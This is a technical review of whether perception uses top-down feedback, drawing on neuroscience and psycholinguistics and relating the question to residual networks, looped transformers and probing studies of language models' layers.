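In the simplest case, each quantity is a single number and $U$ is 1. Suppose the input is 10 and the level above predicts 6. If both are equally reliable and the prediction stays fixed, the estimate settles at 8. If the input is three times as unreliable as the prediction, the estimate settles at 7. The higher level therefore has more influence over the lower one when the view is poor, which would explain why feedback matters most for difficult images.

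Rao and Ballard trained a small network of this kind on photographs of natural scenes. Some of its error units responded strongly to a short bar and weakly to a long one, as many neurons in V1 do. In natural scenes, a line usually continues beyond the small patch that a unit covers, so the higher level predicts long bars well and short ones badly. When Rao and Ballard removed the feedback, the preference for short bars largely disappeared. But inhibition among neighbouring neurons within V1 could produce the same preference, so predictive coding is not the only possible explanation for it in real neurons.

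In *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream are consistent with hierarchical error signals*, Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo (2018) recorded from three successive stages of the object pathway in monkeys that viewed face parts in normal and abnormal arrangements. About 30 milliseconds after their first response, neurons at an intermediate stage began to respond less to normal arrangements than to abnormal ones, while neurons at the highest stage continued to prefer normal faces. Predictive coding implies this pattern, because once the higher stage has recognised a face, a normal arrangement leaves little error at the stage below. The one-way models they tried did not reproduce the reversal.

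Solomon, Tang and colleagues (2021) looked for another kind of prediction error in *Limited Evidence for Sensory Prediction Error Responses in Visual Cortex of Macaques and Humans*. They repeatedly showed a fixed sequence of images and occasionally broke the order. An image out of order should have caused a large error, but responses in V1 and V4 of monkeys, and in electrical recordings from the human scalp, were nearly identical whether the image was expected or not. Predictions about the parts of one picture may work differently from predictions about what comes next.

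The theory is also hard to refute because it gives each area both error neurons, which fire less when a prediction succeeds, and estimate neurons, which may not. In the experiment by Kar and colleagues, IT neurons fired 17% more for challenge images than for control images at around 150 milliseconds. The extra firing could reflect a larger prediction error or additional input from recurrent circuits.

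### Words, letters and speech sounds

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether knowledge of words changes the perception of their parts. McClelland and Rumelhart designed their 1981 model to explain the word superiority effect, which Reicher demonstrated in 1969. Reicher briefly showed people a word such as WORK, a jumble of letters or a single letter, followed by a mask. He asked them which of two letters, say K or D, had appeared in a particular place. People chose correctly more often when the letter had been part of a word than when it had been in a jumble or alone. They could not have guessed K from the other three letters, since WORD is also a word. In the model, feedback from the word strengthens the representation of K, so the mask disrupts it less.

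In 1986, McClelland and Elman extended this design to speech. Their model, TRACE, has units for acoustic features, speech sounds and words, and active word units excite the units for the sounds they contain. It accounts for a finding by Ganong (1980), who played people sounds halfway between *d* and *t*. Listeners tended to hear a *t* before "-ask", which makes the word "task", and a *d* before "-ash", which makes the word "dash".

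Listeners even hear sounds that are absent. Warren (1970) replaced the first *s* of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence with a cough. Nineteen of 20 listeners said that no speech sound was missing, and the other named the wrong sound. To test whether listeners might be noticing a gap and filling it by inference, Samuel (1981) played people some recordings in which noise replaced a sound and others in which noise covered it, and asked them to tell the two apart. They were worse at this in real words than in invented ones, as if the word had supplied a sound that resembled a real one. But a helpful sentence mainly made people more inclined to answer that the sound was there, without making the two versions harder to tell apart.

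Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2000) argued in *Merging information in speech recognition: Feedback is never necessary* that listeners can recognize speech without feedback from the word level to the sound level. A listener's best strategy is to find the word that best fits the incoming sounds. The word level already has those sounds, so sending its conclusion back down gives it no new evidence. Feedback could also hide a mispronunciation that the listener ought to notice.

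Their own model, Merge, has no connection from words to the units that analyse incoming sound. It adds a separate set of decision units, which receive input from both the sound units and the words. Suppose a listener hears "_iss" with a first sound halfway between *k* and *g*. In TRACE, the word "kiss" strengthens *k* at the sound level. In Merge, the sound level stays ambiguous, and "kiss" strengthens *k* only among the decision units. In both cases the listener reports a *k*.

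A person's answer therefore cannot show whether the sound level changed. A one-way system can produce behaviour that looks top-down by combining its levels only when it decides. The same is true of letter perception. In 1994, Grainger and Jacobs reproduced the word superiority effect with a model in which readers can answer from either the letter level or the word level, with no feedback between the two. The 1981 model needs feedback because its answers come from the letter level alone. Similarly, a language model's correct answer about K would not show that the word had altered the model's representation of the letter.

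Another objection is that feedback could count the same evidence twice. Suppose the sound fits *k* and *g* equally well, while knowledge of words favours *k* by 95% to 5%. The correct probability of *k* is then 95%. If the sound level adopted this figure and the word level then treated it as new evidence, the estimate would rise to 99.7% without any new information. McClelland (2013) answered that a suitably designed interactive network avoids this double counting and reaches the correct probabilities. Feedback is therefore compatible with optimal perception, though this does not show that it is necessary.

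### Compensation for coarticulation

To separate the two theories, an experiment has to test whether a restored sound affects other processing at the level of sounds. Elman and McClelland found a way to do this in 1988. When people speak, the mouth's position for one sound affects the next, which phoneticians call coarticulation. Listeners compensate for it, so they are more likely to hear an ambiguous sound between *t* and *k* as *k* after an *s*, and as *t* after a *sh*. Researchers disagree about what causes this compensation. One possible cause, which Viswanathan, Rinzler and Kelty-Stephen (2024) discuss in *Compensation for coarticulation despite a midway speaker change*, is a contrast between the frequencies of neighbouring sounds. But both sides in the dispute over feedback treat compensation as a process that does not involve words.

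Elman and McClelland replaced the last sound of "Christmas" and "foolish" with the same sound, halfway between *s* and *sh*. The next word began with a sound between *t* and *k*, so it could be heard as "tapes" or "capes". People heard "capes" more often after "Christmas" than after "foolish". Knowledge of the first word had apparently restored its last sound at the level where compensation takes place. Merge does not predict this, because its decision units do not influence the sound level.

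Later studies disputed this result. Some sounds follow others more often in English, and a level that represents sounds could learn these patterns without help from words. Pitt and McQueen (1998) chose words in which these frequencies were balanced. Listeners still identified the ambiguous sound according to the word, but the compensation disappeared. McQueen, Jesse and Norris (2009) re-examined a later study that had found the effect. They showed that its direction depended on whether the practice trials used words or nonwords, and that there was no effect when they used both.

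The most thorough attempt since then supports feedback. Luthra, Peraza-Santiago and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Lexically Mediated Compensation for Coarticulation*, suspected that many earlier recordings had been unsuitable. They first checked that listeners reliably restored the missing sound in each word, and that the intact sound caused compensation. Using the recordings that passed, they found the effect in a preregistered experiment with 40 listeners, and again with another 40. The earlier failures may therefore have come from unsuitable recordings, but given the effect's history, replications by other groups would be useful.

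Feedback may be useful even if it is not necessary. Magnuson, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models*, ran the TRACE model with and without feedback. Feedback made recognition faster and more accurate when they added noise to the input. Norris and Cutler (2021) objected that feedback cannot distinguish signal from noise and so amplifies both. Magnuson and colleagues (2024) replied that noise rarely forms the pattern of a whole word, so feedback favours combinations of sounds that form words, and competition between units suppresses the rest.

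Recurrence without such feedback can also reproduce part of what the brain does. Brodbeck, Hannagan and Magnuson (2025), in *Recurrent neural networks as neuro-computational models of human speech recognition*, trained networks to recognise 2,934 spoken words. Their simplest networks have a single recurrent layer that processes the sound step by step, with no connections from the word outputs back to that layer. Activity in this layer helped to predict the magnetic brain responses of people who heard the same words, beyond what the acoustics alone could predict. This match is evidence that the brain carries information forward in time, but it does not distinguish TRACE from Merge.

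Norris, McQueen and Cutler do accept one kind of feedback, which acts on learning. In an experiment they published in 2003, Dutch listeners heard a sound between *f* and *s* in words that normally end in *f*, and afterwards they were more likely to classify similar sounds as *f*. Listeners who had heard it in words that normally end in *s* became more likely to choose *s*. Their knowledge of words had changed how they heard later sounds. This could happen without any top-down effect on the sound a listener is currently hearing, much as backpropagation changes how a transformer processes later inputs without affecting the current forward pass.

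## Whether a one-way stack of layers can do the work of feedback

A one-way network with enough layers can compute anything that a feedback loop computes in a limited number of steps. When a word detector sends activation down to a letter detector, it changes the letter detector's next value, not its current one. So if a diagram has a separate copy of every detector for each moment, all the arrows point forwards. Drawing a recurrent network this way is called unrolling.

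Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, applied the idea to residual networks, or ResNets. These are image classifiers in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, as transformer layers do. If every block computes the same function $F$, the state after block $t$ is

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + F(h_{t-1})$$

The same formula describes a single block that receives its own output once per time step. ResNets had up to 1,202 layers, while the brain recognises objects with about half a dozen visual areas. Liao and Poggio suggested that loops could explain this difference, because they would let a few areas repeat processing steps that would otherwise need many layers.

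The argument also covers feedback between areas. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) unrolls a network of three areas for three time steps. A connection from the third area down to the first becomes a forward connection from the third area at one step to the first area at the next.

### The smudged letter in three layers

The word WORK with its smudged last letter makes a small example. Let $k$ and $r$ be the activations of the detectors for K and R, and $w$ the activation of the detector for WORK. The letters start at 0.5 each and the word at 0. At every update, the word supports K and suppresses R, while K supports the word:

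$$k_{t+1} = k_t + 0.2\,w_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - 0.2\,w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.4\,k_t$$

(The other three letters are left out to keep the arithmetic short.)

Now take a one-way network with three layers and a residual stream of three numbers, $(k, r, w)$. Each layer reads the stream and adds $(0.2w,\ -0.2w,\ 0.4k)$ to it.

| Step | Loop after the update: K, R, WORK | What the layer adds | Stream after the layer: K, R, WORK |
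| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | – | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.4 | 0.04, −0.04, 0.2 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.62, 0.38, 0.616 | 0.08, −0.08, 0.216 | 0.62, 0.38, 0.616 |

The letter values match at every step. Layer 1 only activates the word, and in layers 2 and 3 the word makes the values of K and R diverge. Without the two word-to-letter weights, K and R would both stay at 0.5. So the stack has functional top-down influence, although no layer sends anything to an earlier one.

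A real transformer layer also rescales the stream before reading it and has no labelled slots for K or WORK. But its feedforward part could carry out this arithmetic, as long as the letter and word information is at the same position. If the word is split into several tokens, the causal mask allows only the last of them to use information from all of them.

### GLOM, a design with top-down connections in every layer

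Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, proposed an architecture, GLOM, that applies the same principle to images. It was a design and not a working system. GLOM divides an image into small patches and gives each patch about five vectors, one per level of description. A patch of a portrait might have vectors for a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. At each time step, every vector becomes a weighted average of four contributions:

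- a prediction that one network makes from the level below
- a prediction that another network makes from the level above
- the vector's own previous value
- an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby patches, with similar vectors counting for more.

Over several steps, patches that belong to the same face should settle on the same face vector.

Hinton then turns the time steps into layers, so that a still image needs only one forward pass. Each layer contains all the levels, and a vector in one layer depends on the level above it in the previous layer. This dependence "implements top-down effects during the forward pass".

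GLOM in this form is a transformer with some unusual restrictions:

| | GLOM | Ordinary transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The same in every layer | Different in every layer |
| Levels | A separate vector for each, which interacts only with the levels next to it | No assigned places |
| Attention | Compares and averages the vectors themselves | Uses learned queries, keys and values |

The restrictions change how parts support one another. In an ordinary transformer, a patch that might be a mouth could use a query to look for a nose in the right place. In GLOM, the possible mouth and the possible nose each predict a face, and if the predictions agree, the face level strengthens both parts. An ordinary transformer could learn to do this too, but its design doesn't favor it.

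To avoid counting evidence twice, Hinton has GLOM take the geometric mean of the sources' estimates instead of multiplying them. In the earlier speech example, this would keep the estimate for *k* at 95%.

Researchers have since built partial versions. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) used a small one that runs for ten iterations and combines ellipses into larger shapes. *Modern GLOM* (2026) still describes an implementation as elusive. GLOM therefore shows how a forward pass could contain top-down processing but provides little evidence that it works at scale.

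### Do trained networks refine their estimates?

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) collected results that did not fit the common view that each layer of a deep network computes a new, more abstract description. Removing a layer from a ResNet usually did little harm, and so did many changes to the order of its layers. In a 15-layer network without residual connections, however, removing any layer raised the error rate to about 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories.

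They proposed that a group of ResNet blocks works on a single level of representation. The first block makes a rough estimate of each feature, and later blocks improve it. If $a_i^k$ is the estimate of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ is the value it is heading for, the average error over many images should be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

Greff and colleagues tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet, whose blocks form four groups. The average error was close to zero in the first three groups, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth group, the estimates were too low.

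In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) compared the direction of each block's change to the state with the direction in which a small change would reduce the classification error fastest. The blocks' outputs pointed partly in that direction, especially in the later blocks. In some networks, the first few blocks changed the state drastically while the later ones made small corrections. ResNets therefore seem both to build new levels and to refine existing ones.

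This is weaker evidence for feedback than it may appear, because a block that improves an estimate of a shape from an earlier estimate of the same shape resembles a lateral loop, which Mittal and colleagues do not count as top-down. In top-down feedback, a higher-level estimate changes a lower-level one, as when the word in the WORK example changes the estimate of a letter.

Language models also show signs of refinement. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mostly on mathematical problems, and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half changed later computation considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less, but affected the prediction of the next token just as much. The second half also had almost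 no effect on the processing of future tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly make separate adjustments to the probabilities of the next token.

The second half of the layers leaves little room for a long exchange between levels, in which each step builds on the last, though the first half leaves more. But the main results come from ten math problems, and a mechanism for repairing garbled words might not be active in any of them.

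Another test is to run some layers again. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeated a chosen range of layers in language models without retraining them, and accuracy rose modestly but consistently on several benchmarks. These layers can evidently use their own output. Later layers can also compensate for damage to earlier ones, which *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites as support for iterative refinement. Neither finding shows which level of representation the layers improve.

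### Limits of the unrolling argument

An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, while an unrolled loop repeats the same ones. This does not reduce what the transformer can compute, since its layers could in principle have equal weights. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the one-way network as "strictly more expressive" for the same number of steps. It could, for example, use a word-to-letter weight of 0 in its early layers and 0.3 in later ones. Hinton wanted something similar for GLOM, because top-down predictions are unreliable until the higher levels have formed a reasonable guess.

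Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte call one-way networks a special case of recurrent networks, one without loops. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) instead describes recurrent networks as one-way networks with extra constraints on their weights. The two descriptions are compatible because the first compares the wiring before the recurrent network is unrolled, and the second compares the weights afterwards.

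Different weights in each layer make it harder to tell whether a trained stack behaves like a loop. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) replaced the layers of DINOv2, an image model, with two blocks that each run repeatedly. The replacement kept 96% of the original's accuracy on a standard classification test, and a version with three blocks kept 98%. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) objects that a series of independent layers can give a similar result without repeating any operation. The replacement's accuracy therefore does not show that DINOv2's own layers work as a loop.

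#### A fixed number of steps

A stack also has a fixed number of steps. In the WORK example, K influences the word in one layer and the word influences K in the next, so a round trip takes two layers. At that rate, the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B would allow 63 round trips. Real models may need several layers for each direction, and they first have to assemble the word. A few round trips would still fit easily, and the monkeys' 30-millisecond delay on difficult images is also only long enough for a few extra stages.

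The limit matters more when the number of steps needed varies widely or has no upper bound, as in tracking shuffled cups. A loop can run more steps on difficult inputs, which an ordinary transformer can do only by writing more tokens. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent image classifier that stops once it is confident enough. With different confidence thresholds, it roughly matched the accuracy of three one-way networks of different sizes, using the same average amount of computation.

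#### Settling

Some recurrent networks run until their values stop changing, which means that all the levels agree with one another. A stack stops after its last layer, whether or not its values have stopped changing. The network in the WORK example would not settle even with more steps, because nothing in its weights restrains growth. K would pass 1 at the sixth update.

Trained networks can have the same problem. When Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a 110-layer ResNet for 20 extra steps, its activations exploded, because the block had learned to make a useful correction but not to stop when the correction was complete. After they scaled down the block's output, accuracy on borderline images rose from 43% to 53%, though the test set had only about 51 such images.

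A one-way stack may still reach a clear decision before its last layer. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in which a language model received ambiguous evidence. Early layers represented the ambiguity, while later layers switched abruptly to one of the possibilities. This resembles the way a network with feedback settles on one interpretation, but it could also come from one-way processing with a sharp threshold. Dehaene and Naccache consider the model's lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference from the brain, where loops can keep a representation active after its input has gone.

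#### The cost in parameters

Unrolling also multiplies the number of weights to store and learn, unless the layers share them. In the WORK example, the loop has three weights and the stack without sharing has nine. The loop can learn once that WORK ends in K and use this at every step, but a stack with separate weights has to learn it in each layer that uses it. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that some recurrent networks would become too large to fit in a brain or a computer if unrolled, so a one-way equivalent can exist in theory but be impractical.

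Experiments with ResNets give an idea of the trade-off. Liao and Poggio found that sharing weights across steps cost little accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that straightforward sharing worked badly, but that it improved when each step had its own normalisation statistics and scaling. Liao and Poggio had also needed separate normalisation statistics. These are the results of Jastrzębski and colleagues on CIFAR-10:

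| Network | Parameters | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110 layers, separate weights | 1.73 million | 6.13% |
| 110 layers, shared weights in the later blocks of each group | 0.57 million | 6.62% |
| 38 layers, separate weights | 0.57 million | 6.99% |

Shared weights gave better results than a shallower network of the same size, but slightly worse results than a full set of separate weights.

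#### What training produces

The largest gap in the argument is that a stack may not learn to compute everything it could. A language model may learn an easier way to predict the next token than an exchange between levels. For example, it could learn to map the fragments of a garbled word directly to the correct spelling.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that language models use more of their layers for harder problems. They compared mathematical problems of different difficulty and questions that required different numbers of reasoning steps. In both comparisons, the depth of the important computation stayed about the same. They also trained linear maps to predict the states of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model had spread similar work over more layers. These results show that extra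 depth need not lead to longer chains of computation. They do not rule out top-down influence, which might need only a few layers.

### Whether a repeated layer is one layer or several

Whether a network that reuses its layers has a path from deep layers to shallow ones depends on whether repeated runs of a layer count as the same layer. Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, runs its 48 layers four times for each token, so layer 20 in the first pass can influence layer 5 in the second. If runs that share weights count as the same layer, this is a path from a deep layer to a shallow one.

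Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, number the layers by their place in the computation instead. They treat every run of a layer as a separate "virtual layer", which gives Ouro 192 of them. Counting from 0, the number is

$$v = 48 \times \text{pass} + \text{layer}$$

Layer 20 in the first pass is virtual layer 20, and layer 5 in the second pass is virtual layer 53. Influence from layer 20 to layer 5 therefore runs upwards in the virtual numbering. This numbering lets Wang and Reid analyze a looped transformer with a method designed for ordinary ones.

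If feedback were defined by place in the sequence, however, no system would have it, because causes come before their effects and every loop would become a one-way chain. V1 at 150 milliseconds would be a different area from V1 at 50 milliseconds, so even the brain would have no feedback. Neuroscientists avoid this by identifying an area by its cells, which stay the same over time. The closest equivalent in a neural network is a layer's weights. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) also uses weights to decide what counts as recurrence across layers, and it includes models that repeat shared layers a fixed number of times.

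Whether layers share weights does not always determine whether a network has feedback. Suppose a programmer replaces a layer that runs twice in a loop with two separate layers that have the same weights. The network still computes the same thing. If the programmer then changes one weight in the second layer by a millionth, the layers are no longer identical, but it would be odd to say that feedback has disappeared. The ResNets with shared weights but separate normalisation are a real borderline case.

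Repeating weights also does not guarantee a path from deeper layers to shallower ones. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) examines an image model that applies one block repeatedly. If blocks are counted by their weights, the model has only one, so it has no deeper block that could influence a shallower one. It may still contain several levels of representation, but they would have to share that block.

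It therefore makes sense to identify layers by their weights when asking about wiring. By that definition, Ouro has a path from deep layers to shallow ones, and an ordinary transformer does not. Functional top-down influence does not depend on how layers are identified. In the WORK example, the word raises K from 0.5 to 0.62 in both the loop and the stack, and holding the word at 0 would remove the effect in both.

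## What probes show about levels of representation across layers

To test whether a language model's representation of a word changes its representation of one of the word's letters, researchers first have to find where the model represents each. They mostly use probes and the logit lens, which show the layers at which a property becomes readable. In some sentences, a low-level property changes just after a higher-level one appears, as it would if the higher level had influenced the lower one.

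### How the tools work and how they mislead

To train a probe for parts of speech, a researcher

1. runs the model on many sentences and saves the state of every word at one layer
2. labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on
3. trains a small classifier to predict the label from the state, leaving the model itself unchanged
4. tests the classifier on new sentences and repeats the procedure at other layers.

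High accuracy at layer 8 means that the state there contains enough information to work out the part of speech, but the probe may compute part of the answer itself. Hiraoka and Inui could not read letters from token embeddings with a linear classifier, so they used a small neural network, which could compute things that the model never computes. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that the probe cannot read.

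A probe can also read information that the model hardly uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed part-of-speech information from BERT's states, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse BERT then predicted words. Ordinary probes could read the part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but when the input contained the words to be predicted, removing this information hurt BERT's predictions most at layer 11.

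The logit lens needs no training. It takes the state at a middle layer and applies the step that normally follows the last layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{\ell}) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{\ell})$$

Norm rescales the state, and the matrix $W_U$ turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest score belongs to the token that the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. This only works well if the middle layers represent information in the same format as the last one, and often they don't. The tuned lens, which Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, prefer for this reason, first translates the state:

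$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}\, h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ at each layer until the lens matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. If an early state contains little information about the next token, the best match is a list of common tokens, which can look like a guess by the model.

### BERT and the classical pipeline

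Language-processing software traditionally analysed a sentence in stages. It tagged parts of speech, parsed the grammar, classified names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and decided which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for eight such tasks to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

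One of their measures lets a probe use a weighted average of all the layers and learn the weights. The average layer number under these weights, the "center of gravity", shows which layers the probe finds most useful. For the other measure, they trained a series of probes for each task. Probe $\ell$ can use the embeddings and every layer up to $\ell$, so its gain over the previous probe shows what layer $\ell$ adds:

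$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, parts of speech came first in the order of layers, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Syntactic information was mostly in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across nearly all of them. The 12-layer BERT-base had the same general order.

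Tenney and colleagues then followed individual sentences through BERT-base. Since the embeddings alone were enough to identify 89% of parts of speech, they used a rule to pick out ambiguous sentences. In four of the six that they show, the reading of a name changes from layer to layer:

| Words in the sentence | Early reading | What changed first | What changed next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" | Toronto is a city | Semantic role: Toronto is what someone "smoked" | Type of name: an organisation (the team) |
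| "today", the title of a TV show | A date and a common noun | Type of name: a work of art | Type of phrase and part of speech |
| "china today blacked out a cnn interview" | "today" is a date | Part of speech and type of name: a TV network | Semantic role: the one who acts |
| "the sixth petro basque spill" | An ordinary noun phrase | Part of speech: a proper noun | Type of phrase |

The changes to Toronto and to the TV show run from a higher level to a lower one. The other two changes follow the usual pipeline order. Tenney and colleagues describe BERT as "revising lower-level decisions on the basis of disambiguating information from higher-level representations".

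That causal claim goes beyond the evidence from Tenney and colleagues, which shows only the order in which levels change across layers. They do not count how often a higher level changes first. Each layer's label also comes from a separately trained probe, so a label could change between layers because the two probes differ. Tenney and colleagues call their work exploratory and warn that a probe cannot show how a model uses what the probe finds.

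### Later checks on the pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, found that the evidence for the average order was weaker than it looked. One measure, the expected layer, has a correlation of 0.93 with the order of the pipeline. The other, the center of gravity, has a correlation of only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks.

Niu and colleagues also argue that the expected layer reflects how spread out a task's gains are, as well as how deep they occur. Suppose an easy task makes 90% of its gains in layer 1 and the rest evenly over layers 2 to 24. Its expected layer is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 13 = 2.2. If a harder task makes 60% of its gains in layer 1 and 40% evenly over the rest, its expected layer is 5.8. The harder task seems to belong to a deeper layer, although both make most of their gains in the first. Similarly, in BERT-large,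 gains peaked in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in layer 1 for six of them. They conclude that surface, syntactic and semantic information might just as well run in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

They also built a probe that learns, for each sentence, which layers and which words to rely on, and ran it on ten tasks with 20 random starting points each. The probe did rely on lower layers for surface properties such as sentence length. For syntactic and semantic tasks, however, the rank correlation with the expected layer order was only 0.13. The most useful layer also varied between sentences and between training runs, while the most useful word was much more stable. To identify tense, for example, the probe relied on the verb at every layer.

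Other work supports a rough version of the order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports it for a Dutch model and a multilingual one, though with information more spread out across layers than the peaks suggest. *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) reproduces it without a trained probe, by looking at the words BERT predicts at each layer. But the layers where it finds syntactic and semantic information vary by word category.

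### How training changes the order

The order also depends on what a model learns to predict. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) found that ELECTRA, a relative of BERT trained on a different task, tends to encode linguistic knowledge in deeper layers. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) isolated the effect of the task by training the same six-layer architecture on the same text to predict the next word, fill in masked words or translate. It then estimated how much information each layer's state contained about the input token at the same position.

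In the next-word model, information about the current token declined from layer to layer, while information about the next token grew. The translation model lost much less information about the current token. In the masked-word model, information about the input token declined at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues suggest that the recovered information came from other words in the sentence.

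This recovery looks like top-down processing because the identity of a specific word returns after a phase in which the state was more general. It returns because the training task requires the model to output a word at that position, but this does not explain whether the model reconstructs the word from a more abstract description or from concrete information stored at other positions.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters, also represents meaning later than syntax, but continues to represent syntax in all later layers. The paper paired sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The similarity of these pairs stayed above 0.7 at every layer, on a scale where 0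 means unrelated and 1 means that the sentences have the same nearest neighbours. The similarity of paraphrases was low in early layers, high in the middle and clearly lower again only at the very last layer.

Acevedo and colleagues also removed syntax from each sentence's state by subtracting the part it shared with other sentences of the same grammatical pattern, and removed meaning by subtracting the part it shared with translations of the sentence. Removing the meaning barely affected the syntactic similarity, while removing the syntax had a stronger effect on the semantic similarity. Because they edited saved states after the model had finished, this asymmetry describes how the states encode syntax and meaning. The model may process them quite differently, so the result doesn't establish that syntax influences meaning more than meaning influences syntax.

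### From fragments to words

Words are a better place to look for an exchange between levels, because it is clearer which level is lower. Llama 2, for instance, receives "northeastern" as the fragments *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, none of which means anything relevant. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested in *From Tokens to Words* whether the model combines such fragments into words. They mixed 10,000 real words with invented ones made by shuffling fragments. A simple probe using the state at the last fragment distinguished real words from invented ones with 89% accuracy at layer 13 of 32. Accuracy reached only 61% when the probe used the state at the fragment before it. So the model seems to recognise complete words, not just fragments that often occur together.

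Next, they split words that normally form a single token, for example splitting "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and used a version of the logit lens that compares a state with the input embeddings. By layer 15, the state at the last fragment was closest to the embedding of the whole word in more than 80% of cases. Attention appears to gather the fragments in the first two layers, after which the feedforward parts retrieve the word.

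Kaplan and colleagues also introduced typos by swapping, deleting or inserting letters. At the best layers, the state was closest to the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time, and 66% of the words matched in at least one layer. Removing the preceding text lowered these rates only slightly, so the fragments alone were usually enough. This corresponds to the upward half of the WORK example, in which damaged letters still activate the right word, but it does not show that the word then corrects the letters.

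As a model forms a representation of a word, the word's fragments become harder to read. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify the current token and its neighbours. At the last fragment of a word or name, the probes quickly became unable to identify that fragment and the ones before it in the early layers. This did not happen at other tokens. In McClelland and Rumelhart's model, by contrast, an active word makes its letters clearer. The fragments may survive in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and later layers can still retrieve the earlier fragments from the positions where they occurred.

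Higher-level information seems to help models handle typos. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons and attention heads that are especially active when the input contains typos. Their results suggest that neurons in early or late layers can fix a typo using nearby text, while neurons in the middle layers do the main part of the correction using the wider context. The context might help the model choose the right word without changing anything at the level of letters.

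### From words to letters

A token's spelling is lower-level content that the model never receives directly. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) introduced a probe that tries to spell a token from its embedding alone, one letter at a time. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) reports that models with subword tokens learn a good deal about letters. It suggests that they might learn this partly because some letters go with certain kinds of words, as a final *s* goes with plurals, and partly because training text can split the same string in different ways, which reveals what the string contains.

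To see where a model retrieves the letters, Hiraoka and Inui estimated how much each feedforward neuron contributes to producing the next letter. The important neurons were mostly in two groups of layers, one in the middle and one near the end. For the first letter, the peak tended to be in the middle layers, and for later letters it was near the end. The middle peak was at roughly the depth where their probes' accuracy had jumped.

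When a model spells out a token, word-level information may be producing lower-level content. But an intact token contains no conflicting evidence for the word to override, and many of the tokens were only fragments, such as "somew", which the model can spell without identifying a word. Spelling may therefore be just a table look-up from a larger unit to smaller ones.

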